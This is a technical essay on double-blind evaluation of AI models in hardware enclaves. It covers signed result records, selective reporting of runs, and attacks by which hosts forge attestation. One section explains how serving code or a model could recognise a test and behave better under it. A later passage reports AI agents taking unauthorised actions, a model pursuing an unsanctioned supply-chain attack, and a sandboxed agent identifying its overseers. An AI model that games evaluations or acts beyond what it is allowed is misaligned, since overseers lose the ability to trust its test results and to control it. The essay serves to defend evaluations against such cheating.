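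A clear difference can also have an innocent explanation. If the enclave ran the bare model and the public service adds a system prompt and a filter, the answers will differ even with the same weights. The evaluator can avoid this by testing the whole service in the enclave. Otherwise it faces the same puzzle Dittmar and colleagues faced with Apple's scores.

Repeated comparison works better for detecting changes over time, because the settings usually stay the same. Dittmar and colleagues ran their benchmarks from December 2025 to early March 2026 and repeated selected requests to see whether the model had changed. The results stayed the same, although Apple had announced a new model in January. This is good evidence against a general replacement, but a few repeated requests would not reveal a change that affected only other subjects.

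An auditor could do much better by recomputing individual answers. In a scheme that Gloria Z describes for checking data centres, all traffic passes through a gateway, the company commits to a record of what it computed, and an auditor picks records at random and runs them again in an enclave. For a language model, the record would have to include the random numbers used to pick the tokens. If a share f of the answers came from another model, and each such answer failed the comparison, the chance of missing all of them in n checks would be

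(1 − f)^n.

With f at 1%, 300 checks would miss the substitution only about 5% of the time. The auditor would have to allow for small rounding differences between GPUs, so some answers from the wrong model would pass. Somebody other than the developer would also have to control the gateway, and users' requests would have to stay private during the second run. A zero-knowledge proof could show which model produced an answer without a second run, but Gloria Z notes that it slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

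### A model that behaves differently under test

Volkswagen's cars had the same engine and the same software on the test stand as on the road. Hashes of both would have matched, and the emissions would still have differed, because the software reacted to its surroundings. A model service could do likewise. Its answer depends on the weights W, the settings S, the question x and whatever the program can detect about its environment, e:

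answer = F(W, S, x, e).

Commitments and attestation can keep F, W and S fixed, but they do not stop the service from using a difference in x or e to recognise the test.

The serving code could detect that it is being tested. A test enclave may have no network connection and only one user, who sends thousands of questions in an orderly sequence and never replies to an answer. If the product runs outside enclaves, the code could also check whether the processor's memory encryption is on. A few more lines of code could then add a stricter system prompt whenever these signs appeared.

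An allow-list is a good way to stop the developer's hidden code from recognising a test, because it can also keep that code from inspecting the network, the clock or the processor. The evaluator can then check that the visible code does not pass this information along. This works only if the same code runs in production, since a developer that can deploy different code has no need to recognise the test. Running the product in enclaves built from the same image would also remove most of the clues that a test is under way.

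The model could also recognise a test from the questions. An allow-list can't prevent this because the recognition would happen in the model's ordinary computation, whether the developer had trained it to recognise tests or it had learned to by accident. Production attestation helps because, if the product has the same weights and settings, a user who asks the same question in the same form gets the same kind of answer. A model that refuses every question about dangerous pathogens in the test will refuse those questions from users too, so the evaluator's report would be correct on that point. The result is misleading only if the test questions look different from users' questions.

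Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions with no conversation before them, and few users write like that. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's model scored significantly better on MMLU when they asked it to reason step by step than when they gave it five worked examples. Nothing suggests that the model recognised a test, but its scores changed with the form of the question even though its knowledge was the same. In the same way, a model could be careful when it answers exam questions but careless in conversation.

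An evaluator can look for this by putting the same dangerous request in several forms, including ones modelled on real conversations, and comparing the refusal rates. By the formula above, about 200 answers in each form would usually reveal a drop in the refusal rate from 90% to 80%. Keeping the questions secret also helps, because a developer that hasn't seen their format can't train the model to spot it. Mock questions that the evaluator shares could give the format away, so they should look like ordinary chat messages.

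Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An evaluator could similarly test the production service while posing as a normal customer. An attested service that hides prompts from its operator could keep the test questions private. Because the evaluator would be testing the product itself, it would need no separate proof that the product's weights matched those of the model in the enclave.

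Existing services aren't ready for this. Apple's service has no interface for outside programs, and Dittmar and colleagues found that it limited each access token to about 1,000 requests a day. As few as 400 consecutive requests a day could get a token suspended for a month or two. An evaluator might also be identified by its questions. Anderson and colleagues warn that someone with access to Google's servers could identify users who predictably send unusual requests, even though outside relays hide their addresses. Google's service would protect the questions from individual employees but not from Google as a whole.

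Such a test would also give the evaluator only text answers, without access to activations or fine-tuning. The evaluator would still need a separate enclave for its deeper tests and most sensitive questions. It could then send a few hundred of its less sensitive questions to the public service over several weeks, at irregular times and from different accounts, to check whether customers get a model that behaves the same way.

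## Whether the results can be altered, repeated or withheld

Even if an evaluator tests the right model, either party can misreport the score. Suppose a model refuses 181 of 200 dangerous requests in the enclave, and the enclave sends only that number to both parties. The developer could tell customers that it was 191, the evaluator could tell a newspaper that it was 141, and neither could prove the other wrong. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates developers' self-reported evaluation results as providing "very little confidence" on their own. A developer has just as much reason to distrust an evaluator's unsupported word. A false report could delay a product launch, and the developer can't repeat the test because it has never seen the questions.

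### A signed record of the result

The program in the enclave can prevent this kind of dispute by issuing one signed statement:

record = Sign(H(W), H(I), H(Q), H(G), R, n).

W is the weights, I the inference code and its settings, Q the test set, G the scoring code, R the result, and n a fresh random number that both parties contribute to. The chip can sign a short piece of data from the program along with the enclave's measurements, so the signature also shows which software produced that data. Anyone can check the record without seeing the weights or the questions. Short files, such as a simple scoring rule or a short system prompt, must be hashed with a secret random number.

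Leaving out any one item would let either party cheat.

| Missing item | What the developer could do | What the evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Use a cautious model's score to sell a different model | Blame a new model for an old one's failures |
| Inference code | Add a strict filter for the test and credit the model | Remove the product's filter and blame the product |
| Test set | Pass off a score on easy questions as one from the private test | Drop the questions that the model handled well |
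| Scoring code | Claim that lenient marking was the agreed marking | Change what counts as a refusal after reading the answers |
| Result | Attach a higher score to a genuine record | Attach a lower score to a genuine record |
| Random number | Answer a request for a new test with an old, lucky record | Skip the new test and resend an old failure |

Sun and Choi list a random number among the items that ManaTEE signs, but in their example that field holds a hash of the model. The hash would be the same every time the model ran, so it couldn't show that a run was new.

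The record should also show what the model received. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for public agencies that use a language model to help assess grant applications. That record contains one hash of the application as submitted and another of the text after the agency's software has removed hidden instructions. An auditor can then check whether the agency left out anything else. In a model test, the program might skip questions that are too long for the model, so the record should include the number of questions the model answered.

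Bicakci stresses that attestation can show that the agreed process took place but not that the model made a good decision. Similarly, a developer can't tell from H(Q) whether the 200 questions were fair. The two parties could ask a neutral expert to read the questions and confirm that they match the hash.

### What *Attestable Audits* built

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of such a system (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). After both sides check the enclave's attestation, the developer sends the enclave encrypted weights and the auditor sends it encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the program that issues the record. The enclave then publishes a single overall result and a second attestation in a public log.

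The design also covers use of the model after the audit. A user connects to another enclave, which loads the model only if its hash matches that of the audited model. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model, the prompt and the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer could show the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, and rounded its weights to 4 bits to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, XSum (which tests summarising) and ToxicChat (which they used to measure toxic answers).

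| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Ordinary processor, 4-bit model | Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU and 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor, based on the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' paper. The paper gives the first figure as 21.7, but that compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Most of the enclave's extra cost over a GPU comes from not using a GPU. The enclave made the model only about 10% slower, but it needed a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. That may be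 pessimistic, since Pour Demain measured a 6.7% slowdown on a much larger model.

Anyone who reads the log can verify that an enclave running the published software tested a model with a particular hash, using test code and data with a particular hash. According to the paper's text, the attestation also covers the result, but in the printed procedure the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and the test, then publishes the result separately. Following that procedure literally would let someone attach a different score to a genuine attestation. This is easy to fix by including the result in the signed data. The paper also leaves out protection against replayed messages. It excludes attacks that block the service, so it doesn't deal with a party that stops a run on purpose.

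### Marking the answers outside the enclave

In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave both collects and marks the answers. But many safety tests need human judges, or a second model too large to fit in the same enclave. In the 2026 pilot, staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit evaluator, decrypted and marked the answers themselves. Trask and colleagues do not mention a signed record of the result.

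If people mark the answers outside the enclave, it can sign the answers but not the score. The evaluator could count 40 genuine refusals as harmful answers, and a developer that sees only the total couldn't object. To prevent this, the enclave could hash each question and answer together with a secret random number and sign the list of hashes. The parties would also commit to the marking rules before the test. If the developer disputed the score, a neutral expert could pick 20 of the 200 pairs at random, check them against the hashes and mark them again. If 40 answers were wrongly marked, the expert would have only about a 1% chance of missing them all. The developer still wouldn't see the questions. Judges often disagree about borderline answers, so the expert should look only for clear errors.

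When the enclave scores the test, neither side can change the score, though hidden scoring code could still be unfair. A neutral expert can later read the code and use its hash to confirm that the enclave ran that version.

### How much a score rises when someone picks the best run

A signed record shows that a run took place, but not how many others did. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, its score changes from run to run. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score from k independent runs is

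μ + c_k·σ,

where c_k is about 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs is therefore expected to be about 3 points above the mean. A single run has only a 7% chance of scoring that far above the mean, but ten runs have a 50% chance that at least one will.

Real scores behave much like this. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeatedly tested AI agents on the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Ten identical runs with one model, Qwen3-32B, had a mean score of 22.3% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The formula predicts a best run 2.8 points above the mean, and the actual best was 25.2%, or 2.9 points above. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, but small differences in rounding and in how the server groups its work still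 changed the answers.

Scores on small tests can vary much more. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, reports a standard deviation of 6.5 points on its 32 easy tasks. That estimate comes from only three runs, but if it's right, the best of ten runs would be about 10 points above the mean.

Picking the best run matters most when there is a pass mark. If a model has to refuse 90% of dangerous requests and its scores average 88%, again with a standard deviation of 2 points, it has a 16% chance of passing in one run and an 82% chance of passing at least once in ten. An evaluator that wanted to make the model look dangerous could instead publish the worst of ten runs, about 3 points below the mean, and the record of that run would be genuine, as would the record of the best one.

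### Unpublished variants on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that developers can choose among several results comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks models using visitors' votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The site let companies test variants privately and publish a score only for the one they released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed comparisons from January to March 2025 and found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants before it launched Llama 4. Google had tested 10.

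Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't tell how much Meta gained from testing 27 variants. To get some idea, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the margin of error. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any company could test several variants.

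Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site, and LMArena was defending its ranking. The researchers' simulations are not good evidence of the size of the effect. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another, and LMArena objects that the result depends on how much variation they assumed. But nobody disputes that companies could test variants without publishing the scores. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still allows this for unreleased models. Once a test of a public model begins, however, the site will not stop it and will publish the score.

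*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on Chatbot Arena's side of the dispute, distinguishes between choosing a variant that really is better and choosing one that was merely lucky, and treats the first as a proper use of a benchmark. That seems right, as long as the developer then releases the chosen variant. On Chatbot Arena, new votes gradually remove the luck from that variant's score. An enclave test ends after a fixed set of questions, so the luck stays in the score unless the evaluator tests the chosen variant again.

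The second test should use new questions, because the variant may have suited the old ones by chance. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect by splitting the tasks of existing benchmarks in half, finding the top model on one half and scoring it again on the other. On average, the first score was wrong by about 2.4 points.

A ranking can favour lucky models even if each developer submits only one, because when many models have similar ability, the one at the top has probably had some luck. Xu and colleagues estimate that the leading score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Keeping the questions private doesn't prevent this, so an evaluator that ranks several models should say which differences are too small to trust.

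### Switching off an unwelcome run

The host that launched the enclave can switch it off before the run ends, leaving no result to sign. This is most useful if the host already knows how the run is going. A host that saw each score first and discarded every run below the mean would raise the expected published score by 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.6 points in the earlier example. A host that knew nothing about the score could waste time by stopping runs but could not bias the result. The enclave should therefore release no partial scores, and the host shouldn't receive the final score before the other parties do.

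Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues propose, the parties can send the result to just one of them. An evaluator who doesn't receive it can't report a failure, and a developer who doesn't receive it can't disprove a false report. Sending a copy to both is better, but a host that controls the network could let its own copy through and block the other.

The enclave could get around this by encrypting the signed record once for each party and sending both copies to an independent log as a single entry, over an encrypted connection. The host could still block the entry, but it wouldn't know the score when it did. Once the entry was in the log, both parties could read their copies.

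### Registering runs before they start

The log can also show how many runs there were. Before the test, the developer and the evaluator would sign a plan that states the hashes, the number of runs, which score they will publish and what happens after a crash. The enclave would then do the following for each run.

1. It sends a signed entry with the run's number and random number to the log, and waits for a receipt before it decrypts the questions.
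2. It runs the test without releasing partial scores.
3. It sends the encrypted result to the log as a second entry.

In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave publishes one attestation when it starts and another when it finishes. Keeping both in the log would expose unfinished runs, because a run with only the first entry has failed or been switched off. Schnabl and colleagues do not propose logging both.

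The log has to be append-only, meaning its keeper can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. It can chain its entries with hashes, as an enclave's runtime registers do. Removing an aborted run would then change every later hash, and anyone who had kept one of those hashes would notice. The log should be public, or at least open to people outside the two organisations.

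The parties need a fair rule for unfinished runs. Counting each one as a zero would stop a developer from shutting down a run that is going badly, but it would also let an evaluator that hosts the enclave lower a model's score by interrupting its runs. It would be fairer to repeat the run, publish the number of failures next to the score and require the host to explain them. One failure in ten runs may be due to a hardware fault, but six in ten should make people doubt the host's scores.

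Secretly repeating a test is harder in a double-blind setup than on Chatbot Arena, because each new enclave has new keys. The developer can't try another variant on the private questions unless the evaluator sends them again, and the evaluator can't repeat the test without the weights. The program must also block a second run in the same session. But a developer could still take the same model to several evaluators and publish the best report, and outsiders would notice only if the evaluators shared a log.

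Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Developers might object that this would reveal their unreleased products. To avoid that, the log could identify variants only by their hashes and encrypt their scores, while still showing how many runs came before the published one. The published score would have to come from new, registered runs of the released model.

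Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs for each score. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points and the parties agree in advance to publish the average of five, the standard deviation of the published score is 2/√5, or about 0.9. This protects both parties equally, the developer from one unlucky run and the evaluator from one lucky run.

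## Who controls the machine, and what that lets them do

Hashes, allow-lists and signed records are useful only if the operator can't read the enclave's memory or sign with the chip's keys. According to Trask and colleagues, the operator would have to collude with the chip vendor to do either. They add that physically inspecting the memory would not let the operator recover the data, but accept that the scheme would fail if the chip's secret numbers leaked.

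In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks in which someone with access to the server recovered secrets without the vendor's help. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

### What people with access to a server have recovered

The attacks broke three kinds of enclave. Intel's SGX is an older design that protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which suits a large model better.

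| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclaves broken | SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Intel servers affected | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| Cost of the equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers recovered | Access to read and change protected memory | The SGX attestation key | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD enclave |

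Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace and that an attacker might reach the server through maintenance staff or government surveillance. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which needs only second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

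The TEE.fail attack, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, matters most for testing large models because it works on recent servers and on TDX. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports extracting attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. It also reports recovering signing keys from a program inside an enclave on AMD's Zen 5 server chips. The AMD result shows that an operator can take a secret out of an enclave, but not that the operator can forge the chip's attestation reports.

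Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The fall in price makes hobbyists a threat to anyone who sends secrets to strangers' computers, but it matters less in a double-blind evaluation. A company that had spent tens of millions of dollars training a model could have afforded the old price, and so could a well-funded thief who wanted to copy the model.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. A technician who could only open the case would need an accomplice or a stolen password. The operator already controls both the hardware and the operating system.

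### A false report with a genuine signature

With a stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any report they liked for an unprotected machine. Suppose an evaluator received such a report and ran every check before sending its 200 questions. The signature would be valid, and the certificate would lead back to Intel. The nonce would be fresh because the forger had just received it, and the measurements would match the reference values because the forger had copied them into the report. The evaluator would then use the temporary public key to set up an encrypted connection to the forger's computer and send the questions over it.

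An independent verifier would make the same mistake, since the only false information in the report is that it came from an enclave. The verifier could reject keys it knew had leaked, but an operator that had stolen a key from its own server would probably not disclose the theft.

A cloud company needs to compromise only one chip to target a particular customer. A Google engineer who writes as deeglaze explains in *Move fast, make shit* that the company decides which machine runs each job, so it could send that customer's job to the one machine whose secrets it had extracted. If the company instead assigned jobs at random across 10,000 suitable servers, one compromised server would expose only one customer in 10,000.

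Adding a GPU does not solve the problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user checks an Intel report on the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report on the GPU. Chuang and colleagues defeated both checks by breaking only Intel's. They presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, then ran a chat program for a language model with no enclave protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

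CENSUS links the GPU's report to a particular server through the CPU's report, so a forged CPU report breaks the link. The user has to trust both Intel and NVIDIA, and a failure at either can expose the data.

Researchers who design attestation for AI models often leave this problem out of their threat models. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about large models and their data, treats the host's software as hostile but excludes attacks that use devices on the memory bus or physically swap GPUs. That suits a customer who trusts the data centre's physical security, but not an evaluator whose test runs in the developer's own building.

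### Why the vendors have not fixed it

Chip vendors do not claim to protect an enclave from an operator who physically tampers with the hardware. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are outside the scope of its protection. In its earlier reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it would not register them as vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue, and that users should understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report by Battering RAM's lead author and colleagues.

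Both companies had published these limits years earlier, so they have not broken a promise. They expected the operator to secure the building and the chip to protect against malicious software. Chuang and colleagues argue that many people use enclaves to avoid having to trust the operator, which goes beyond what the vendors offered. A double-blind evaluation hosted by one of the parties has the same problem, because the other party has to trust the host.

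A software update could not fix the underlying weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way server chips encrypt memory. With the same key, the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. This encryption is built into the processor's hardware, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change it. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

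Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but Intel discontinued them, partly because of their poor performance. Chuang and colleagues explain that the newer encryption allowed the protected memory to grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A model with 200 gigabytes of weights could not run in 512 megabytes, so the change that let enclaves hold large models also removed a defence against the server's owner.

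Vendors sometimes fix flaws that allow particular physical attacks. KU Leuven says Intel and AMD released software fixes after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team that SecurityWeek reports needed only $10 of equipment. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access, which AMD fixed as an extra precaution. Intel also offers an integrity check on its newer Xeon chips that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail affects those chips too.

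### Attacks without a visit to the server

Installing an interposer requires someone to open the machine, but some AMD servers can be attacked through software alone. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, report that a malicious host could read and change an AMD enclave's memory and forge its attestation reports this way. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, also used only software to extract the root secret of an AMD EPYC Milan processor, which let them forge an attestation report for any firmware version.

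WhatsApp's auditors had asked for a firmware check that relies on AMD's separate signing key for each firmware version. The Milan result undermines that check. Anyone who has the root secret can derive every key, so a signature from a Milan chip no longer shows which version is running. Shen and Qin claim the result only for Milan, the first generation of AMD servers with SEV-SNP. The parties to a test could refuse to use Milan chips.

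Software attacks also widen the group of possible attackers, which could include an administrator working from another country or an intruder who has taken over the operator's network. In these cases, an honest operator could still lose the secrets.

### Four places to put the machine

In what follows, the host is whoever has physical control of the server, which may not be the party that launches the enclave. An evaluator that rents a server from a cloud company, for example, can launch the enclave and switch it off but has no physical access to the motherboard.

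**The developer's data centre.** The developer already has the weights and the code, but it still needs the allow-list and the output limits to protect them from the evaluator's code. The evaluator has much less protection. A dishonest developer could forge a report, receive the 200 questions on an ordinary machine and read them. It could answer them with a more cautious model or write the answers by hand, then sign a record with the hash of its commercial model and a refusal rate of 99%. A public log would not expose the fraud, because the ordinary machine could register its runs like any other. The developer could therefore break assurances 3, 4 and 5.

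**The evaluator's data centre.** The questions never leave the evaluator's building, and the evaluator knows that its own machine reported the weights' hash honestly. But the developer has to send its weights to a server that it can't guard. If the evaluator forged a report, the developer's key service would send the decryption key to an ordinary computer, where the evaluator could copy the decrypted weights. Limits on the enclave's output wouldn't prevent this, and a 200 GB model fits on a memory card. The evaluator could also read the inference code and sign any score, so a dishonest evaluator could break assurances 1, 2 and 5. It could also put the commercial model's hash on another model's answers, which would falsify the test's half of assurance 4.

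If an independent cloud company controls the machine, it could take the weights and code from one party and the questions from the other, then alter the results. It has less reason to do this than either party, but it may favor the developer, because a developer that rents thousands of GPUs is a far more valuable customer than an evaluator that rents one for an afternoon. Trask and colleagues consider collusion between the cloud company and the chip vendor. After the memory-bus attacks, each party should worry more about the other colluding with the cloud company or one of its employees.

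When the developer's parent company owns the cloud, the developer has little to fear from the owner, and the data centres are probably better guarded than the evaluator's. For the evaluator, this is close to testing in the developer's own building, because the company that could read the questions profits from a good score. Google's 2026 pilot took this form, and Google's services also verified the attestation report. Separate teams and internal controls might stop an individual model researcher from reaching a cloud server, but they can't stop the parent company if its managers decide to cheat. NCC Group's consultants reached the same conclusion about Google's Private AI Compute.

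The table shows which party each assurance depends on, meaning the party that could break the assurance by attacking the enclave or the records the enclave signs.

| Who hosts the enclave | 1. Weights do not leave | 2. Code and architecture stay hidden | 3. Questions and methods stay hidden | 4. Model tested is the one deployed | 5. Results complete and unaltered | Also trusted in this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
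| Developer | Developer, with its own asset | Developer, with its own asset | Developer | Developer | Developer | Chip vendors, verifier |
| Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator, with its own asset | Evaluator for the test, developer for the product | Evaluator | Chip vendors, verifier |
| Independent cloud | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company for the test, developer for the product | Cloud company | Chip vendors, verifier |
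| Developer's parent | Parent | Parent | Parent | Parent for the test, developer for the product | Parent | Chip vendors, verifier (which may be the parent) |

The developer appears throughout the fourth column because the product stays where it is when the test is moved. If the developer runs the servers that answer customers, it could forge those servers' attestation reports too. Customers' software would then confirm that it had reached the tested model when it had reached a different one. If the product runs on another company's cloud, that company could help with the forgery or refuse to.

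The chip vendors appear in every row because a party that doesn't host the machine can verify it only through their signatures. CENSUS found that Intel could re-sign a false report, but Intel would still need someone to direct the evaluator's connection to the false machine. A dishonest verifier would need the same help. Each party can remove the outside verifier from the list by checking the report itself, but must still rely on the vendor's certificates.

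A parent company that designs its own chips could hold every role in the last row. Google already runs Gemini on its own AI chips in Private AI Compute. If an evaluation used such a system, with Google as operator, chip designer and verifier, the evaluator could not rely on the argument that cheating requires collusion.

### The evaluator's own security

A developer can refuse to let an evaluator host its model because it doubts the evaluator can keep other people away from the server, even if it believes the evaluator is honest. Installing an interposer requires physical access to the machine, so the locks, cameras and background checks around it help protect the weights. A large cloud company can spread the cost of these measures over many customers, which a non-profit with one server room can't do.

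The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been fairly open about its own difficulties. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which it published in October 2026, describes recent changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remains. Smaller evaluators probably have more left to do than AISI, which is a government body and has been given more access by developers than most evaluators get.

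AISI has also disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. A later post examines why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which targets people through software they depend on. In a separate experiment, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of its research.

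A developer that sends its weights to an evaluator relies on the evaluator to control what leaves the test environment, and in the cyber test that control failed. The OpenClaw experiment is more of a warning to the evaluator, whose own secrets a model may pick up from its surroundings. None of these disclosures describes stolen weights, however, and the tests involved agents, which can take actions, whereas a double-blind evaluation may need only questions and answers.

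AISI has used AI models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and an organisation that looks for faults will find more of them, so it would be unfair to conclude that AISI is less secure than evaluators that publish nothing. A developer deciding where to send its weights should ask other evaluators what faults they have looked for.

The risk also grows with the number of evaluators. Suppose that each evaluator had a 1% chance per year of losing the weights, and that the failures were independent. A developer that sent its weights to ten of them would face a yearly risk of

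1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

The developer has to store the weights on its own servers, so giving an evaluator a copy would add to the risk of theft it already runs. The damage from a theft would also be permanent, whereas an evaluator that loses its questions can write new ones, at some cost. The developer's refusal to share the weights is therefore understandable, but it doesn't make the questions any safer in the developer's data centre.

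Enclaves still help an honest evaluator that wants to host the model. If an intruder breaks into its network but can't physically reach the server, the weights remain encrypted in memory, provided the chip has no software flaw like those in the AMD servers. The evaluator would then have to convince the developer that nobody could physically reach the hardware. It could do that more easily by renting a server from a company that already guards data centres.

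### What a cloud company would gain by cheating

Cloud companies have strong commercial reasons not to attack their customers. Deeglaze, an engineer at a cloud company, argues that such an attack "makes no business sense" unless someone forces the company to do it. Deeglaze adds that customers have to trust their host anyway, because no system is unbreakable to someone with physical access. Deeglaze has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound for most customers.

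The host's temptation can be put as a simple comparison. Let G be what the host would gain by cheating, p the chance that someone finds out, and L what the host would then lose. Cheating doesn't pay if

p·L > G.

Suppose an independent cloud company would lose $10 billion in business if customers learned it had broken into an enclave, and the chance of discovery was only 1%. The expected loss from breaking in would be $100 million. Nobody would pay the company close to that much for 200 test questions, so the evaluator is fairly safe. The developer is less safe, because a leading model's weights could be worth more than $100 million to a rival or a government.

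The comparison looks much worse for the evaluator when the developer is the host. By cheating, the developer might avoid a delay to a product launch that could be worth billions. Discovery is also less likely, because any evidence would be on the developer's own premises. A parent company is somewhere in between, because it also gains from the launch, but its cloud business has many other customers who would be alarmed to learn that it had cheated.

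A company with good reasons to behave honestly can still employ someone dishonest. A technician who sold a model's weights would keep the money, while the employer would suffer most of the loss. KU Leuven's example of maintenance staff is therefore a serious concern for an independent cloud, even if its managers are trustworthy. To use TEE.fail, the technician would need control of the operating system as well as physical access, so a company can make the theft harder by giving the two kinds of access to different people.

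Governments can also compel a host to cooperate. Deeglaze writes that colleagues in Russia were forced to act at gunpoint, and sees enclaves as a way to make an honest host unable to hand over data under a secret legal order. The cloud company can make any changes it is forced to make to its software easier to notice by signing the software and publishing each version at least a couple of weeks before using it. But these measures don't protect against an interposer. A developer that sends its weights abroad should therefore consider which government has power over the data centre, particularly if the evaluator is part of that government.

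The host usually supplies the enclave's start-up firmware, which gives a government another way into the enclave. Amazon publishes its firmware in a form that outsiders can rebuild. Deeglaze says that Microsoft once tried letting customers supply their own firmware, but too few wanted to maintain it. Deeglaze estimates that building this option would cost a cloud company at least $20 million. Two organisations running one short test are unlikely to persuade a cloud company to spend that much.

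Even when the developer hosts the machine, an enclave changes what it would take to cheat. On an ordinary server, the questions can accidentally end up in a log and later in the training data, which is what worries Trask and colleagues. If the enclave's software keeps no such log, someone at the developer would have to steal a key or attack the machine on purpose to get the questions, and others at the company might notice or refuse to help. This is a large improvement for an evaluator that mainly fears carelessness. An evaluator that suspects the developer is willing to commit fraud would need the server to be somewhere else, or proof of where the chip is and who can reach it.

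## What the 2024 and 2026 pilots did and whom they trusted

OpenMined has taken part in two pilots of double-blind evaluation. The first, in 2024, used a server belonging to Microsoft, which was neither the developer nor the evaluator, but the model and the questions were public. The second, which Google announced in August 2026, tested a proprietary Google model with unpublished questions on Google's own server.

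### The 2024 rehearsal

Staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) took part in the first pilot. Neither organisation put a real secret at risk. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a confidential test.

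In their 2024 report, Trask and colleagues describe three computer systems. Anthropic and the institute each kept its asset on a PySyft server in its own cluster. The third system was the enclave, on a machine in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The three could exchange data only after staff had opened the firewalls between them and both organisations had approved the connections.

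A researcher at either organisation could write the test code using mock assets, then submit it with rules for its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Reviewers at both organisations read all the code and signed it. The enclave received the model and the five rows, ran the code, returned the result to the researcher who had proposed the test, and shut down. Both organisations could follow the steps in a shared log.

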